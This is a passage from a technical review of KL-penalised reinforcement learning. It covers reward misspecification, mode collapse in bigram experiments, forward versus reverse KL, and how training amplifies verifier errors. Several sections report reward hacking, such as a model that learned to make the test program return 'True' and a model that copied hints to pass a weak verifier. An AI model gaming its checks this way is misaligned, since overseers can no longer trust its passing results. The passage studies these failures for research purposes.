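| After G | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| After S | 0.05 | n/a | 0.18 | 0.28 |

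The optimal policy is most likely to write S at the last position, where an S can't reduce the chance of a later one. It is slightly less likely to write S at position 2, because an S there makes another S less likely at position 3.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not explain why, in one large-scale study, expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilted distributions here follow nearly the same pattern. The gain in proxy reward divided by the square root of the KL stays between 0.85 and 0.93 for every λ. This pattern must hold close to the base model, because the gain there is about λ times the variance of the proxy and the divergence is about λ² times half that variance. But the table compares the end points of different training runs, while the study followed reward during training.

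### Why true reward rises and then falls

A small increase in λ changes the probability of each sequence at the rate p(y) · (r(y) − E[r]). Sequences with a proxy reward above the policy's current average gain probability, and those below it lose. Multiplying by the true reward and summing gives

d E[true] / dλ = covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy.

True reward rises as long as its covariance with the misspecified reward is positive over the current policy's outputs, and it peaks where that covariance reaches zero.

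In the base model the average proxy reward is 0.54, so every sequence with at least one S gains probability. Nearly all of these sequences are good, and the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.89. By the peak in true reward, the average proxy reward has risen to 1.59. Sequences with a single S, which have a true reward of 1, are now below average and lose probability, while all the sequences with adjacent jokes gain it. At λ = 5 the correlation between proxy and true reward is −0.84.

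The next table shows how each policy distributes probability. The last column shows the base model tilted by the true reward instead, with the pressure set so that the KL divergence is also 1.40.

| Sequences | Proxy | True | Base model | Proxy tilt, λ = 2.5 | Proxy tilt, λ = 5 | True-reward tilt, KL 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGG | 0 | 0 | 51.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| GGS, GSG, SGG | 1 | 1 | 43.2% | 35.3% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
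| SGS | 2 | 2 | 3.8% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 56.1% |
| GSS, SSG | 2 | 0 | 1.75% | 17.4% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| SSS | 3 | −1 | 0.05% | 6.1% | 55.9% | 0.0% |

At a KL of 1.40 nats from the base model, tilting by the true reward gives an expected true reward of 1.53, while tilting by the proxy gives 1.05. The proxy's flaw therefore lowers the expected true reward by 0.48 at this KL. No policy within 1.40 nats can do better than 1.53, because tilting by the true reward reaches a given expected true reward with the lowest possible KL.

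The KL penalty limits how much true reward can be lost. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected value of any bounded reward changes by at most the reward's range times √(KL/2). True reward has a range of 3 here, so if the KL stays below 0.02 nats, expected true reward can fall by at most 0.3. The same limit applies to gains, and actual changes are usually much smaller.

The penalty does not correct the ranking of outputs. GSS and SSG have the same proxy reward as SGS, so they keep their odds against it, and the flawed share of two-joke sequences is 32% in the base model and in every proxy column. SSS has a higher proxy reward than SGS, so its odds against SGS are multiplied by e^λ at every λ above zero, even where true reward is still improving. SGS is 76 times as likely as SSS in the base model, and it remains more likely until λ = ln 76 = 4.33.

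So the protection comes entirely from the low probability the base model gives to SS. Suppose it instead wrote S with probability 0.2 after either token. Each token of the tilted policy would then be S with some probability q, independently of the others, and expected true reward would be 3q − 4q². This peaks at 0.56 when q = 3/8, which the policy reaches at λ = 0.88. With the same rewards and penalty, the peak would come at a much smaller λ than for the first base model and be about half as high. The β at which true reward peaks for the first base model, 0.42, would give too weak a penalty for the second.

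### Is there always a single peak?

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that appears to guarantee the shape of this curve. They mainly study methods that use the proxy without any training, such as best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Their theorem covers any family of distributions over proxy values that a single parameter controls, which includes tilting with λ. It has three conditions:

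- Raising the parameter must favour higher proxy values, in the sense that the ratio of new to old probability strictly increases with the proxy value.
- The rate at which the log-probability of a proxy value changes with the parameter must strictly increase with that value.
- True reward must be bounded and non-negative.

Under these conditions, they conclude, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

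Tilting meets the first condition because the ratio is proportional to exp((λ₂ − λ₁) · r), and the second because the rate is r − E[r]. Khalaf and colleagues assume that every output has its own proxy value and that these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model. The values in the G/S example are far from even, but the theorem doesn't require an even spread. Several sequences also have the same proxy value, and grouping sequences by their number of S tokens removes these ties. Sequences within a group keep their relative odds, so each group's average true reward is the same at every λ: 0, 1, 1.37 and −1 for zero, one, two and three S tokens. Adding 1 to every true reward makes them all non-negative and only shifts the curve upwards. The example therefore satisfies all three conditions.

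The theorem is false in this generality. Take four outputs with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities in the ratio 1 : 0.1 : 0.001 : 0.000001. This example satisfies all three conditions. Expected true reward is 0.09 at λ = 0, 0.61 at λ = 3.5, 0.39 at λ = 6 and 0.89 at λ = 9, so the curve turns twice. The proof relies on a theorem by Karlin that limits how often an average can change sign when the weights shift while the function stays fixed. But in the proof, the function also changes with the parameter.

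A narrower claim survives, and it covers the G/S case. Write s for e^λ and ask when expected true reward equals some level c. Multiplying through by Z turns the question into a polynomial equation:

0.512(0 − c) + 0.432(1 − c)s + 0.0555(1.37 − c)s² + 0.0005(−1 − c)s³ = 0.

By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive solutions is at most the number of sign changes in the coefficients. For every c, these coefficients change sign at most twice, so the curve takes any value at most twice. With a second turning point, it would take some values three times, so it has at most one. The same argument works whenever the average true reward at a given proxy level rises and then falls once as that level increases, but in the counterexample it rises, falls and rises again.

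The distinction matters when tuning λ. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm looks for the setting where true reward stops improving. For a version of best-of-n that chooses among the samples with probabilities tilted by the proxy, that setting is the point of zero covariance. In the counterexample, HedgeTune could stop at the first peak, near 0.61, although true reward later approaches 1.

HedgeTune also needs true-reward scores for a calibration sample, because proxy scores alone aren't enough to locate the peak in true reward. In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when the two disagreed on only the top 5% of answers, tuning λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n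 once n reached about 50. Other tests used proxies trained on simulated preferences. Some of these conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for those the best setting was λ = 0, which leaves the base model unchanged.

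## Why can training miss the policy that the KL penalty selects?

The tilted distribution maximises the penalised reward among all possible policies. Training can miss that maximum because the architecture cannot represent it or because gradient ascent settles on a worse policy. Dymetman's bigram experiment shows both problems. Its verifier is correct and only the policy family is misspecified, so the outputs lose variety, and the trained policy writes the same one of nine correct sequences almost every time. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few outputs although many others are equally good.

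### The target when rewards are 1 or 0

For a verifier, simple formulas give the pass rate of the tilted distribution and its KL cost. They need only the base model's pass rate, A. Tilting multiplies the weight of every accepted sequence by e^λ and leaves the rejected ones alone, so the new pass rate is

m = A · e^λ / (1 − A + A · e^λ).

In other words, the odds of passing are e^λ times what they were in the base model. Solving for λ gives

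λ = ln(m/(1 − m)) + ln((1 − A)/A),

and the divergence from the base model is

KL = m · ln(m/A) + (1 − m) · ln((1 − m)/(1 − A)).

Because λ depends on A, the same β sets different target pass rates for different base models. With a β of 0.45, the target is 90% for a model that starts at 50%, but only about 50% for one that starts at 10%. Dymetman argues that the target pass rate is a more meaningful setting than β, and that developers could derive β from it after estimating A on a batch of samples. In a large model, A also varies between prompts, so a single β sets a different target for each prompt.

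As λ grows, m approaches 1 and the KL divergence from the base model approaches −ln A, which is 2.3 nats for a base pass rate of 10%. The policy approaches the filtered model, which is the base model with all rejected sequences removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one. Correct sequences keep the odds they had relative to each other in the base model, so none of their variety is lost. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't favor the filtered model over a policy that repeats one correct sequence, because both have an expected reward of 1. In theory, a small but non-zero β therefore gives almost perfect accuracy and keeps the variety.

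### What the bigram policy learned

The tokens are 0, 1 and 2, and a three-token sequence passes the verifier if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The base model's probabilities are drawn at random and are only mildly uneven, and about 35% of the sequences it generates pass. The policy has one table for the first token, one for the second given the first, and one for the third given the second.

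Dymetman computed the objective and its gradient exactly, by enumeration, and ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent at each of several values of λ. The results were:

| λ | β | Entropy (nats) | Where the probability went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%; the rest across about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%; 111: 20%; 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97%; 020: 1.7%; 010: 0.5% |
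| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

Entropy starts at about 3.1 nats near the base model and is about 2.0 in the filtered model. At λ = 5, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a bigram policy can produce by copying the previous token. The filtered model gives the other six correct sequences a combined probability of about 49%. The tilted distribution at λ = 5 would pass almost 99% of the time and keep all nine correct sequences in their original proportions.

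Total variation distance measures how far the policy is from the filtered model. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it runs from 0 to 1. At large λ the distance settles near 0.67. Dymetman searched the same bigram family for the policy with the smallest distance and found one at 0.37, so the architecture alone doesn't account for the 0.67. But the closer policy may fail the verifier more often, since a distance of 0.37 allows up to 37% of its outputs to fail.

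The distance is also an unreliable warning sign. It falls at first, for λ between about 2 and 5, because moving probability from wrong sequences to correct ones reduces it, even if that probability goes to too few of the correct ones. Someone who stopped the sweep there would have concluded that the penalty was working.

The pattern held for eight random base models with pass rates from 25% to 42%. At λ = 50, the trained policies averaged a 99.6% pass rate and a distance of 0.70 from the filtered model.

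### Why perfect accuracy leaves three sequences

A bigram policy that always passes can write at most three of the nine correct sequences, one for each middle token. If it sometimes writes 0 and then 1, it must always write 0 after a 1 in the middle. It can therefore never open with 2 and continue with 1, because that sequence would need to end in 2. In the same way, each middle token can follow only one opening token. The policy could write 000, 111 and 222, for example, or 000, 010 and 020.

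Whether it's worth giving up the other six depends on λ. If we divide the training objective by β, the advantage of policy π′ over policy π is

λ · (m′ − m) − (KL(π′‖base) − KL(π‖base)),

where m′ and m are their pass rates. The KL terms don't change with λ, so when λ is large enough, any advantage in pass rate outweighs any loss of variety.

Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them correct, and a base model that passes half the time. One policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the correct outputs in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.44 nats, and its distance from the filtered model is 0.07. A second policy passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.22 nats, and its distance from the filtered model is 0.54. The second policy has the higher objective once λ exceeds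 (1.22 − 0.44)/0.05, or about 15.6, even though it is farther from the filtered model.

If the filtered model were available, it would beat both at large λ, since it always passes and has the lowest KL of any policy that does. The conflict arises only when the policy family excludes it. In the experiment, the remaining policies with high pass rates are narrow. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction about language models in general, not as a theorem. Memorising one correct answer takes a single confident choice at each position, whereas reproducing the filtered model requires the choices at different positions to fit together.

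### From three sequences to one

This argument explains the collapse to three sequences but not the further collapse to one. A policy that always writes 000 has a distance of 0.67 from the filtered model, so the filtered model gives 000 a probability of about 33%. It gives the three copying sequences together about 51%. Multiplying by the base pass rate of 0.35 gives base probabilities of roughly 0.11 for 000 and 0.18 for the three together. Always writing 000 gives a KL divergence from the base model of −ln 0.11, or about 2.2 nats, while writing all three in their base proportions gives about 1.7 nats. Both policies always pass, so the one that writes all three has the higher objective at every β above zero.

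The policy at λ = 5 has nearly those proportions, with 000 making up about 65% of the three. At λ = 10 and above, training stopped at a policy that scores worse on the training objective itself. Dymetman attributes the whole decline, down to "ever fewer" outputs, to the misspecified family, but these figures suggest that the last step is a failure of optimisation.

A remark in the same paper supports this reading. Dymetman also trained a trigram policy, in which the third token can depend on both earlier ones, so the policy family was large enough to include the policy that the KL penalty selects. Training still collapsed at large λ when it started from the base model. Starting from the solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse, although the objective was the same. The eight-seed check also supports this reading, because average entropy at λ = 50 was 0.23 nats (standard deviation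 0.27), which is too high for all eight policies to have settled on a single sequence.

When β is small, the penalty is probably too weak to guide the early steps, so the reward gradient dominates and the policy shifts quickly towards whichever correct sequences are easiest to make more common. Once almost every sample passes, only the penalty distinguishes a policy that produces one correct sequence from a policy that produces three. The difference of about 0.45 nats then changes the objective by 0.045 at β = 0.1 and by 0.0045 at β = 0.01.

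Recovery is also slow because the gradient for an option shrinks with the option's probability. Suppose two correct sequences are equally likely in the base model, but the policy has cut the probability of one to 1 in 10,000. If each sequence has its own parameter, then with β = 0.01 and the experiment's learning rate, the KL penalty would raise that probability to only about 1.015 in 10,000 over 8,000 steps, which is far too little to undo the collapse.

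### How does a bigram policy start from a trigram model?

Dymetman does not explain how the bigram policy was derived from the trigram base model, writing only that it was "initialized at the base model". A bigram policy cannot equal a trigram model in which the first token affects the third, so Dymetman must have converted the base model somehow. The obvious method is to copy the tables for the first two tokens and average the third token's probabilities over the possible first tokens, weighted by how often the base model produces each one. Averaging the underlying parameters instead would give slightly different numbers.

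With base probabilities this even, the mismatch is about 0.06 nats by a rough calculation, compared with about two nats for the final collapse. The limit of three sequences doesn't depend on the starting point. But the last step seems to depend on the path, so the conversion could affect which sequence survives. Anyone repeating the experiment should state the method and expect the KL divergence to start above zero.

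### Reversing the divergence

Dymetman proposes training the policy to match the filtered model directly by minimising the forward KL, KL(target‖π). Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL, KL(π‖target), which weights each sequence by how often the policy writes it, so a correct sequence that the policy never writes adds nothing. The forward KL weights sequences by the target's probabilities and is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a sequence that the target can produce.

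The reverse KL can't be used with the filtered model as the target because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong sequence nonzero probability, as ordinary language models always do. The forward KL is finite for such policies.

In the bigram experiment, though, minimising the forward KL works poorly. The resulting policy has a forward KL of about 1.0 from the filtered model, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But it passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. It produces the third token with the right frequencies after each middle token, but without reference to the first token, so the first and third tokens match little more often than chance. A policy with this architecture cannot have both perfect accuracy and more than three sequences, whichever divergence is used.

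Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, explore the range between the two directions. Dymetman is one of the co-authors. They use a family of divergences with a setting α, where α = 0 gives the forward KL and values approaching 1 give the reverse KL. For a policy that passes with probability m, they show that the divergence from the filtered model splits into two parts:

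(1 − m^α) / (α(1 − α)) + m^α · D.

The left-hand part penalizes wrong answers. D is the same divergence computed on correct answers alone, so it measures how unevenly the policy covers them. As α approaches 1, the left-hand part grows without limit and dominates the other part.

Their small example has three outputs, of which the verifier rejects the middle one. The filtered model is (0.5, 0, 0.5).

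| Policy | Pass rate | Forward KL (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 66% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.1 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 90% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 90% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.6 |

The untrained base model (top row) ranks best of the three under the forward KL, even though a third of its answers are wrong. At α = 0.99, the two policies that pass 90% of the time score almost the same, although one of them has almost stopped giving one of the correct answers.

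### Evidence from large models

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the idea on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In their method, a correct proof earns more credit if the policy now writes it less often than the filtered model would. At α close to 1 this difference disappears and every correct proof earns the same, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each:

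| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty made the model more accurate per attempt, but the model could no longer solve 11 problems that the base model could solve given enough tries. On one problem, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. With lower values of α, the model remained able to solve more problems, as the theory predicts.

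The case against the standard penalty is weaker. GRPO with β = 0.1 came within three problems of the best α, and within 1.3 percentage points on single attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues tried only that one strong penalty, on one model and one kind of task. As in the bigram experiment, it is also unclear whether α matters because it changes the best policy within the family or because it changes the path of training. They suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

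Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, changed the direction of the KL in a different way. They kept the base model as the reference, rather than the filtered model, and applied the forward KL only to prompts that the base model already solved reliably. On the remaining prompts, the policy had no penalty. They trained Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, to write database queries for a benchmark called Bird. They then tested it on Bird, on another query benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics, which was not part of the training:

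| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On the training task, the direction of the KL made no real difference. The forward KL better preserved skills that the training did not exercise. This may be partly because the forward-KL runs also rehearsed stored correct answers from the base model, which the standard reverse penalty does not involve. In a separate, more direct test of mode collapse, the researchers built a base model that wrote queries in five styles. After training with the reverse KL, most outputs were in a single style, while the forward KL preserved much more of the mix.

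*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that with a fixed KL penalty, forward or reverse, or a fixed Jensen–Shannon penalty (a symmetric relative of the KL), the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy once that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. As the lead grows, the probability concentrates more slowly under the forward KL. For example, if two strategies are equally common in the base model, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.01, the optimum gives the weaker strategy a probability of about 0.005% under the reverse KL and about 5% under the forward KL. The theorem concerns penalties added to a reward, so it doesn't apply to methods that match the filtered model, where all correct answers count equally.

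The value of matching the filtered model depends instead on the verifier being right. Lean's checker is close to ideal in this respect. With the earlier two-token verifier, which checks only the last token, 57% of the filtered model's outputs would be wrong, and a training method that reproduced this model perfectly would preserve the variety of its wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

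## When does training amplify a flaw that the base model already exploits a little?

A base model often produces a few wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The optimum under a KL penalty preserves the odds between equally rewarded outputs, so in theory these answers should make up the same share of accepted answers after training as before, at least on any one prompt. Experimental results are mixed. In some experiments the trained policy seems to inherit its reward hacking from the base model, while in others training amplifies a rare exploit until it dominates.

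### Inheritance and amplification in language models

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward came from the tasks' original tests (about three per task) in one set of runs, and from about a hundred automatically generated tests per task in the other. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the larger suite rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. After 400 steps, the two sets of runs differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks.

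The base model's errors predicted where these false positives would appear. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured what share of the passing ones failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training. In a follow-up that Zhang labels exploratory, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models' on nine of eleven persistent leaks. An audit found that just under half of the false positives were actually wrong programs. The others had causes such as faulty extra tests and time limits.

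Random verifier errors also do little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports runs in which the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers. Raising the share of wrong answers it accepted from 5% to 50% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, with one seed per setting. Random errors don't reward the same wrong answer every time, so they give the policy nothing consistent to exploit.

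*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning strongly amplified cheating. Its models solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a file, but they can cheat by altering the puzzle or the program that tests the solution. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. The models almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, yet one with seven billion parameters ended up cheating on 96% of problems, nearly always by making the test program return "True". *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with 10% cheating examples, and training on the proxy reward again quickly taught the exploit.

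Even there, training did not always amplify the flaw. Only two of eight models learned to cheat without the contaminated fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat even with it. The studies on the two sides differ in their models, tasks and flaws, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

### The same wrong answer on one prompt or on all of them

Li and colleagues isolated one such difference in a multiplication testbed with 64 prompts and 100 possible answers. The policy is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one planted wrong string, such as 97. The setups range from a different wrong string for each prompt to a single wrong string shared by all 64, and the verifier's false-positive rate is the same in every setup.

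In the base model, the hacked share (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) averages 0.128. After training, it falls to 0.025 when the verifier accepts each wrong string for only one prompt, but averages 0.160 when the verifier accepts the same wrong string for every prompt. True accuracy reaches 0.974 in the first condition and 0.840 in the second, even though the two verifiers have the same error count.

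Policy-gradient training compares each answer's reward with the average reward on that prompt, which for a verifier is the pass rate, V. An accepted answer is 1 − V above the average and a rejected answer is V below it. The size of the update for each answer is proportional to both this difference and the answer's probability. When prompts share parameters, an update for the string 97 at one prompt also changes its probability at the others.

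Suppose 97 is equally likely on every prompt, all prompts influence each other equally, and a fraction u of them accept it. The combined push is then proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

In the base model, V is 0.475. If 16 of the 64 prompts accept 97, the fraction that accept it minus V is 0.25 − 0.475 = −0.225, so training tends to suppress 97 even on the prompts where it is rewarded. If all 64 accept it, the difference is +0.525, and training tends to amplify it. The fraction needed for amplification rises with V, so training can amplify a wrong answer early on and suppress it later.

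The real network is less uniform. When only one prompt accepts a wrong string, the base model produces that string about 3.3% of the time on that prompt and 0.5% of the time on the others. The accepting prompt, one of 64, therefore holds about 9% of the string's total probability. Whether training amplifies the flaw depends on this share, weighted by how strongly the prompts influence each other, rather than on the number of prompts. The formula also leaves out other effects of sharing that are about as large. In checks during training, it correctly predicted the direction of the other prompts' influence for 93% of averages over prompts, but for only 70% of individual prompts.

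Li and colleagues also tested a fixed base model that gave a particular wrong string a similar probability on every prompt. They changed only which prompts accepted the string. Training suppressed the string even when half the prompts accepted it, as the formula predicts, because V eventually exceeds one half. When all prompts accepted the string, a higher learning rate raised the hacked share by about 44 percentage points.

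### Separate parameters remove the effect

To check that sharing the network across prompts is responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same base model, and trained each copy only on its prompt. Each doubling of the number of prompts that accept the same string raised the final hacked share by an average of 2.1 percentage points with the shared network, but by only 0.2 points with separate copies, which is within the noise. When all 64 prompts accepted the same string, the copies reduced the hacked share by 9 points and reached 95.9% accuracy. The number of prompts accepting the same string also had almost no effect on a lookup table with separate entries for each prompt.

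So a testbed built from such a table cannot show this effect, however many prompts it has, because what the policy learns on one prompt does not affect its output on another. A testbed with one prompt or none, such as Dymetman's experiment or the earlier example with plain sentences and jokes, cannot show it either.

Training can amplify such a flaw in a literal bigram model with several prompts, because the prompts share rows. Suppose the prompt is a single token, P or Q, and the answer has two tokens. The model samples the first answer token from the prompt's row and the second from the first answer token's row, which both prompts share. On P, the verifier accepts the correct answer, AA, and also a wrong one, AB. In the base model, B follows A 20% of the time, so 20% of the accepted answers on P are wrong.

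With exact gradients, the rewards on P don't change this share, since both continuations of A earn the same. The outcome depends on Q:

- If Q accepts only AA, training makes B less likely after A, and the hacked share on P falls towards zero.
- If AB is the correct answer to Q and the only one accepted there, the hacked share on P rises towards 100%.

With a separate table for each prompt, the share on P would stay at 20% in both cases.

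### Seeds and learning rates

The average of 0.160 for a string that all prompts accept depends heavily on one run. Of the ten seeds, five ended below the base model's 0.128, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56. Without that run, the average would be 0.114. These runs show that training suppresses a wrong answer less when prompts share it, but they don't show that training reliably amplifies it.

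Training amplifies the flaw much more clearly at other learning rates. The table shows the average change in the hacked share, in percentage points, over ten seeds. Adam is a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

| Training method and learning rate | One prompt accepts each wrong string | All prompts accept the same string |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients with Adam, 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
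| Exact gradients with Adam, 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients with Adam, 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Exact gradients with Adam, 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO, 0.0003 | −10.2 | −3.2 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| GRPO, 0.003 | −7.7 | +86.9 |
| Plain gradient ascent, 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |

In every row, the hacked share ends higher when all prompts accept the same string, but whether it rises or falls relative to the base model depends on the learning rate. A developer would have trouble noticing the difference, because when all prompts accept the string, Adam reaches a verifier reward of 1.000 at learning rates of both 0.001 and 0.003, even though the hacked share rises by 3 points at one rate and 60 at the other.

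A KL penalty pulls the hacked share back towards its value in the base model, as the theory predicts. This can do harm when unpenalised training would have suppressed most of the wrong answers. For example, when only one prompt accepts each wrong string, a penalty of β = 0.3 returns the hacked share to its starting value and lowers true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

The results also suggest fixing verifier errors that are shared across prompts first. Li and colleagues built a base model with one wrong string that the verifier accepts for every prompt and another that is specific to each prompt. They compared two repairs, each removing 64 accepted wrong answers. True accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared string and 90.9% after removing the prompt-specific ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

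They propose that the same mechanism could explain the disagreement among the larger studies. The false positives in Zhang's tests are specific to each task, while overwriting the test program in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues works on every task. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly prompts influence each other in either experiment. It also doesn't fit perfectly, because Zhang found a stable rate of false positives rather than the suppression that Li and colleagues see with prompt-specific errors.

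### A head start can be enough

Separate parameters remove the influence of other prompts, but they don't preserve the odds between equally rewarded answers. In July 2026 Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, published a toy model with one task and three possible actions. The policy has one parameter per action and converts the parameters into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates and normalises them. An exact gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to

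probability of the action × (reward of the action − average reward).

If two actions have the same reward, the more likely one gets the larger increase and moves further ahead. Geodesic proves that its lead keeps growing in the limit of very small steps. Suppose a policy starts with a 30% chance of giving a correct answer, a 10% chance of giving a wrong answer that is accepted, and a 60% chance of giving an answer that is rejected. By the time 89% of its answers are accepted, the hacked share, meaning the share of accepted answers that are wrong, has fallen from 25% to 12%. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the hacked share rises from 75% to 88%. The tilted distribution would have left it unchanged in both cases.

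When training uses sampled answers, chance can give one action a head start. Geodesic ran simulations in which the two best actions began exactly equal, and different runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. The mixtures varied more between runs when batches were small and the learning rate was high.

Geodesic also considers a hack that earns more reward than honest work. The policy can solve only 80% of tasks honestly, while the hack always succeeds, so the average reward is 0.8 for honest work and 1 for the hack. If both start out equally likely, the policy learns to hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns to work honestly first. But once the average reward reaches 0.8, honest work is no better than average, and further training reinforces only the hack. In this model, making the hack rare at the start delays it but doesn't prevent it. With sampled answers,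 even the delay is uncertain, because a few early hacks can be enough to make the policy learn the hack first.

### Answers that share features

Parameters can also link different answers to the same prompt. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* studies this in a contextual bandit, a task in which the policy sees a prompt and picks one response from a fixed list. There are eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 wrong responses that the verifier accepts and 16 wrong responses that it rejects. Each response has four numerical features, and the policy's only parameters are one weight per feature, so training cannot change the probability of one response without affecting others.

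The verifier accepts two thirds of the policy's responses at the start, and training follows the exact gradient. Proxy reward rises in every case, but true reward depends on the initial hacked share:

| Initial hacked share | True reward during training |
|---|---|
| 10% | Rises |
| 30% | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | Falls |

The difference comes from one feature, which averages +1 on accepted wrong responses, −1 on correct responses and −0.5 on rejected responses. Training favours values that are more typical of accepted responses than of rejected ones. The break-even point is a hacked share (the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong) of 25%, where accepted responses also average −0.5. With an initial hacked share of 10%, accepted responses average −0.8, so training favours low values and therefore correct responses. At 30% they average −0.4, so training starts to favour wrong responses.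 As these become more common, they raise the average further, and training favours them more strongly.

The effect on true reward also depends on the rejected responses. With the initial hacked share still at 30%, moving the rejected responses' average on this feature to +0.5 made true reward rise throughout the period shown, while moving it to −1.5 made true reward fall after a brief rise. The feature averages are the same on every prompt, and each prompt alone would push the weights in nearly the same direction, so sharing weights across prompts is not the cause here. A bigram table can therefore produce this kind of amplification with a single prompt, since different sequences use the same rows.

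In all three toy models, gradient training can change the mix of right and wrong among accepted answers, and the direction of the change depends partly on the base model's probabilities. Rising proxy reward does not show the direction, and the initial hacked share is not enough to predict it. In the multiplication testbed, an initial share of about 13% can shrink or grow, depending on which prompts the same error is accepted for. In the bandit, the outcome from an initial share of 30% depends on the features of responses that earn no reward.

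*Verifier Errors in RLVR* includes a test of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 language model on the digit-replacement task whose verifier checks only the last two of twelve digits. Each prompt also contains a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model can pass by copying the hint. After fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the model passed 69.5% of the time and was right 30.5% of the time. Twenty rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty raised the pass rate to 99.4% and cut accuracy to 2.2%, with the same pattern in all five seeds. Copying works on every prompt, which fits the explanation by Li and colleagues. It may also pass more reliably than an attempt to solve the task, as in Geodesic's example with unequal rewards, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

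Adding information about correctness to the training reversed the result. In another set of runs from the same starting point, the researchers checked a random quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely. Accuracy reached 95.2%, and the pass rate was almost the same as before.

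## When can a policy exploit the reward at almost no KL cost?

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the expected value of a bounded reward can change when the KL divergence is small. The limit grows with the reward's range, so it is weak if a few outputs have enormous rewards. A policy can also change its behaviour completely with a divergence of only a few nats, which looks tiny when averaged over a long text. Two papers from 2024 use these points to argue that a KL penalty may not prevent a policy from exploiting a misspecified reward. A bigram model can reproduce much of both arguments, with some adjustments.

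### Rare outputs with enormous errors

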